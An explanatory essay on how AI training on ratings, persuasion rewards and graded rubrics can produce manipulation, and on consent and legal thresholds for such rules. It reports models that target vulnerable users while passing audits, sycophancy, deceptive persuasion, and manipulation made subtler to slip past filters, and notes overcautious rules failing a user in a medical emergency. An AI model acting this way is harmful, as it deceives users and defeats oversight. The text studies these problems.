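Suppose a model is trained on user ratings, and 98 of every 100 users give a low rating to a reply that encourages them to take drugs, while two give it a high rating. If the model treats everyone alike, it scores best by refusing to encourage anyone. But if something in the conversation reveals which two users want encouragement, the model can get high ratings from all 100 by encouraging only those two. Training on these ratings does not penalize this behavior, even if the encouragement harms them.

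Such a model would do well in most audits because its average behaviour is good, and an auditor who tests it with ordinary users may never see the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often missed it. A test based on a reasonable person has a similar weakness, since the people at risk respond differently from most people.

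The simulated users were cruder than real people, and a language model wrote their side of the conversation. But something less extreme soon happened with real users. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, even though the company's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals, and it withdrew the update within days. Publishing a rule therefore isn't enough if training rewards something else.

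Competition for an audience can have the same effect as ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

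These experiments might explain how a companion app could learn to keep users talking after they say goodbye, if its developer rewards it for long conversations. They don't show that this happened at any particular company.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained models directly for persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured how much participants' opinions changed and fact-checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

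One of their methods used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how persuasive a reply will be. The chatbot drafted several replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Training methods like this one made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, compared with up to 27 percent from changing their instructions. Personalising the arguments had a much smaller effect. With a reward model, a small open model could persuade people about as well as a version of GPT-4o, so a company wouldn't need the best model available to build a persuasive chatbot.

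The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But as models made more claims, a larger share of those claims were wrong. With this instruction, 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-up the researchers tested, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. The methods that made models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate.

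When the researchers told a model to use deceptive information, it didn't become significantly more persuasive, so the false claims may not be what persuaded people. It's more likely that people respond to a large number of relevant-sounding facts, and that a model that has to produce so many runs out of true ones.

If so, better models can persuade with fewer false claims. In the UK disclosure experiment, which used instructions from this earlier work, a newer model got about 96 percent of its claims right. As models improve, a rule against false statements would therefore do less to limit a persuasive chatbot. It would still prevent a good deal of harm, because people are better informed when a chatbot changes their opinions with mostly true claims than with false ones.

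### From a rule to graded examples

The rule "Do not manipulate users" is too vague to train on directly, so the developer needs example conversations and a way to score the replies. OpenAI describes how it does this when it tests models against its Model Spec.

For each rule, the researchers write difficult prompts that test it. For each prompt, they write a rubric, a short guide to what a good or bad reply would contain, and some hypothetical replies. People label each reply as complying with the Spec or breaking it, and the researchers then score the same replies with the rubric. If the score and the human label disagree, someone checks whether the rubric was wrong, the automated grader misread it, or the person mislabeled the reply. Once the rubric works, the model under test answers the prompt and a grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, scores its reply.

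A developer can use the same kind of score in training, for example to teach the rule that an assistant mustn't invent requests from third parties. One prompt could offer the assistant a fee for getting Ana to agree and give it a file with no message from her doctor. A reply would fail the rubric if it stated or implied that the doctor had asked for her records. A second prompt could include a real message from the doctor, and a reply that left it out would fail. Without the second prompt, the model could score perfectly by never mentioning doctors.

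A model learns little from easy examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several rules lead to the same reply. A model could learn all of them without learning what to do when the rules conflict. For manipulation, useful pairs of examples would differ in only one respect. For instance, one might appeal to a daughter's real fear and the other to a fear the model made up.

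Vague rules also produce inconsistent models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on 300,000 scenarios that forced them to choose between values. In more than 220,000, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially. The researchers linked high disagreement to problems in the text of OpenAI's Spec. Disagreement can also reflect differences in companies' values, but if models trained on the same rule disagree about what it requires, the rule probably needs revision.

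There is good evidence that a well-defined failure is easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. An agent can try hundreds of methods, but only if it can use a score to see which ones worked.

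The word "well-characterized" in the title matters because researchers can check a model's false statement against a document that contradicts it, but they have no comparable way to score whether a sixth request impairs someone's choice, or whether months of conversation have changed what she cares about. Success with measurable failures may not carry over to these. It might even draw attention away from them, since a company can report steady progress in reducing deception while its model gets better at applying pressure.

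Training against a poor measure of manipulation can also make a model's manipulation harder to detect. Williams and colleagues tried to stop their models from manipulating users by mixing in safety training and by having another model filter out bad examples. This helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. A grader that looks for the eight cues in Google DeepMind's tests carries the same risk, because a model could learn to avoid overtly guilt-inducing phrases and make the same appeal in a gentle tone.

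### Whether legal thresholds should carry over

Courts have spent more than a century deciding which lies invalidate consent, but judges set those thresholds for reasons that mostly don't apply to training AI models. A model trained to follow the same thresholds would be allowed to lie about the year a clinic opened but not about a doctor's request.

Judges in criminal cases worry about punishment. The Court of Appeal in *Lawrance* didn't want everyone who lies about money or marriage to be guilty of rape, and Justice Gorsuch didn't want to imprison a babysitter. When a developer lowers the score of a reply that contains a small lie, nobody goes to prison, and the model just becomes less likely to write such a reply.

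Contract law has to protect settled transactions. If a buyer could cancel a sale because of any false remark, sellers could never safely spend the money, and third parties would suffer too. A training rule applies before anyone has agreed to anything, so it doesn't undo a deal that people already rely on.

Courts also leave small wrongs alone because lawsuits are expensive. A false claim that only two places are left on a ten-dollar course isn't worth suing over. But if an AI sales assistant has a million conversations a day and makes this claim in one of every thousand, it tells a thousand lies a day, and a single change to its training could remove most of them.

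A stricter rule against false statements is also easier to enforce. A grader only has to compare the statement with the facts, whereas a materiality test requires it to know what matters to the particular user, which may depend on something she said months ago. A model trained under a materiality test also has to learn which lies it won't be penalized for, which is a bad thing to teach a system that knows its users well.

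Ordinary people such as Sommers's participants think many lies leave consent intact, but that isn't a good reason to relax the rule against lying either. A developer can agree with them and still train its model not to lie.

The case for strictness is weaker for influence in general than for false statements, because people often need an assistant to change their minds but almost never need it to lie to them in earnest.

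OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, included the rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one example, a user insists that the earth is flat, and the ideal assistant briefly corrects him, then says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a review of that version on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that "if information changes someone's mind, that is a feature". In reply, someone suggested that models should lean towards helping people decide and say openly when they are trying to persuade. The current Spec lets a model take a side when someone asks it to.

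An overly strict rule against emotional appeals could harm people who need medical care. Suppose a woman with chest pain tells an assistant that she'll wait until Monday to see anyone. A good friend would tell her that she might die, that her children need her, and that she has to call an ambulance now. A crude grader would score that reply badly for appealing to fear and guilt and for creating urgency. But the fear is justified, the urgency is real, and her children matter to the decision. A model that had learned to avoid all three might list the possible causes of chest pain without urging her to call an ambulance.

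Frank criticism is another example. If someone asks whether to put his savings into a restaurant, the honest answer may embarrass and upset him. A rule discouraging replies that make users feel bad would push the model back towards the flattery OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o.

Negotiation is a harder case, such as when an assistant haggles over a car lease for its user. People generally accept that both sides may hide their price limits, and some accept outright bluffing. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude could refuse to reveal the user's limit but couldn't name a false one. That may occasionally cost the user money. The rule still seems reasonable, because if assistants negotiate for millions of people and any of them might lie, nobody can rely on what an assistant says.

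The strictness of a training rule should depend on how much good the behaviour does when it is honest. A rule against sincere false statements can be much stricter than the law while preventing little good. An equally strict rule against emotional appeals would also block honest appeals that help people, so Anthropic's condition that they be accurate and relevant is better than a ban.

One part of the law should carry over to training, which is the courts' practice of asking separately whether someone did wrong, whether the consent was valid and what should happen next. A low score deals only with the first question. If a model has already obtained a yes by lying, training it not to lie again does not help the user whose records are on their way to a clinic. The model also needs to learn when to stop and ask again, and distinguishing a lie about the act the user agreed to from a harmless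 lie about a date can help it decide.

### Agreeing in advance to be persuaded

People often want someone to push them, such as when they hire a personal trainer or ask a friend to talk them out of calling an ex. An assistant that applies this kind of pressure on request isn't manipulating the user, and neither is the smoker's nagging app.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's new Spec gives the example of a user who asked GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering the cake without asking her about it would ignore her earlier request, while flatly refusing would take that request too far. The recommended reply is to ask whether she wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding.

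This answer is sensible when the choice is about cake. She still has the right to change her mind, but her earlier request gives the assistant permission to ask one question about dessert that would otherwise be annoying. It doesn't permit a lecture about her weight or repeated appeals to her guilt. The Spec separately warns models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

A gambler may ask a casino to refuse him entry for a year, even if he later begs to be let in. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. It seems fair to hold the gambler to his request because he made it calmly, knew exactly what he was asking for, and expected to resist later. An assistant could offer something similar, such as a lock on a betting account, but it would need a much clearer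 request than a remark about wanting to cut down.

The user must also have made the request herself. The new Spec requires models to distinguish what a user said from what they inferred about her. This matters especially here because an assistant that notices that a user often procrastinates could easily conclude that she would appreciate a push. She might, but the assistant is only predicting what she would agree to. It can ask whether she wants reminders, but it doesn't have her permission to nag until she says yes.

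A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough either. A user who accepts a contract that lets an assistant "use persuasive techniques to improve your experience" doesn't know what it will try to persuade her of, how, or who will profit. A useful request would have to settle those points. For example, "Until June, remind me every evening to go for a run, and be harsh about it if I make excuses" specifies the aim, the method and the time limit, and leaves her free to call it off.

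It is harder to say whether someone can agree in advance to be deceived. Suppose a runner tells her coaching app that it may lie about how far she has left, because she always runs further if she thinks she is nearly home. She has consented to the false belief, so it isn't deception on Anthropic's definition. The arrangement resembles role play that she has set up herself, and nothing seems wrong with it.

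But permission to lie is hard to limit. If the runner feels a sharp pain and asks whether it is safe to go on, she needs a true answer and needs to know that it is true. The app could lie only about distance and answer truthfully whenever she asks it to stop pretending. Without a reliable way to make it stop pretending, she couldn't find out whether it was still keeping to what she had agreed to, and her permission would mean very little.

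Agreeing to be persuaded is also different from agreeing to whatever the persuader wants. The runner who asks for harsh reminders hasn't agreed to run. She can still say no each evening, and if she says yes, that consent has to be valid too.

Suppose Ana had told her health assistant in January, "I need to get my records to a clinic, and I always put it off. Keep asking me until I do it, and make me feel bad if you have to." In March she refused five times and agreed to the sixth request. The five extra requests and the guilt were her own idea, so it would be strange for her to complain about them. If she had said at the third request that she no longer wanted to send the records, the assistant should have checked whether she was putting it off again or had changed her mind, and accepted her answer.

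The fee still matters. When Ana asked in January for help with something she wanted to do, she presumably assumed that the assistant would push her for her own sake. If a clinic was paying it to win her agreement and she didn't know, her permission didn't cover selling to her on the clinic's behalf.
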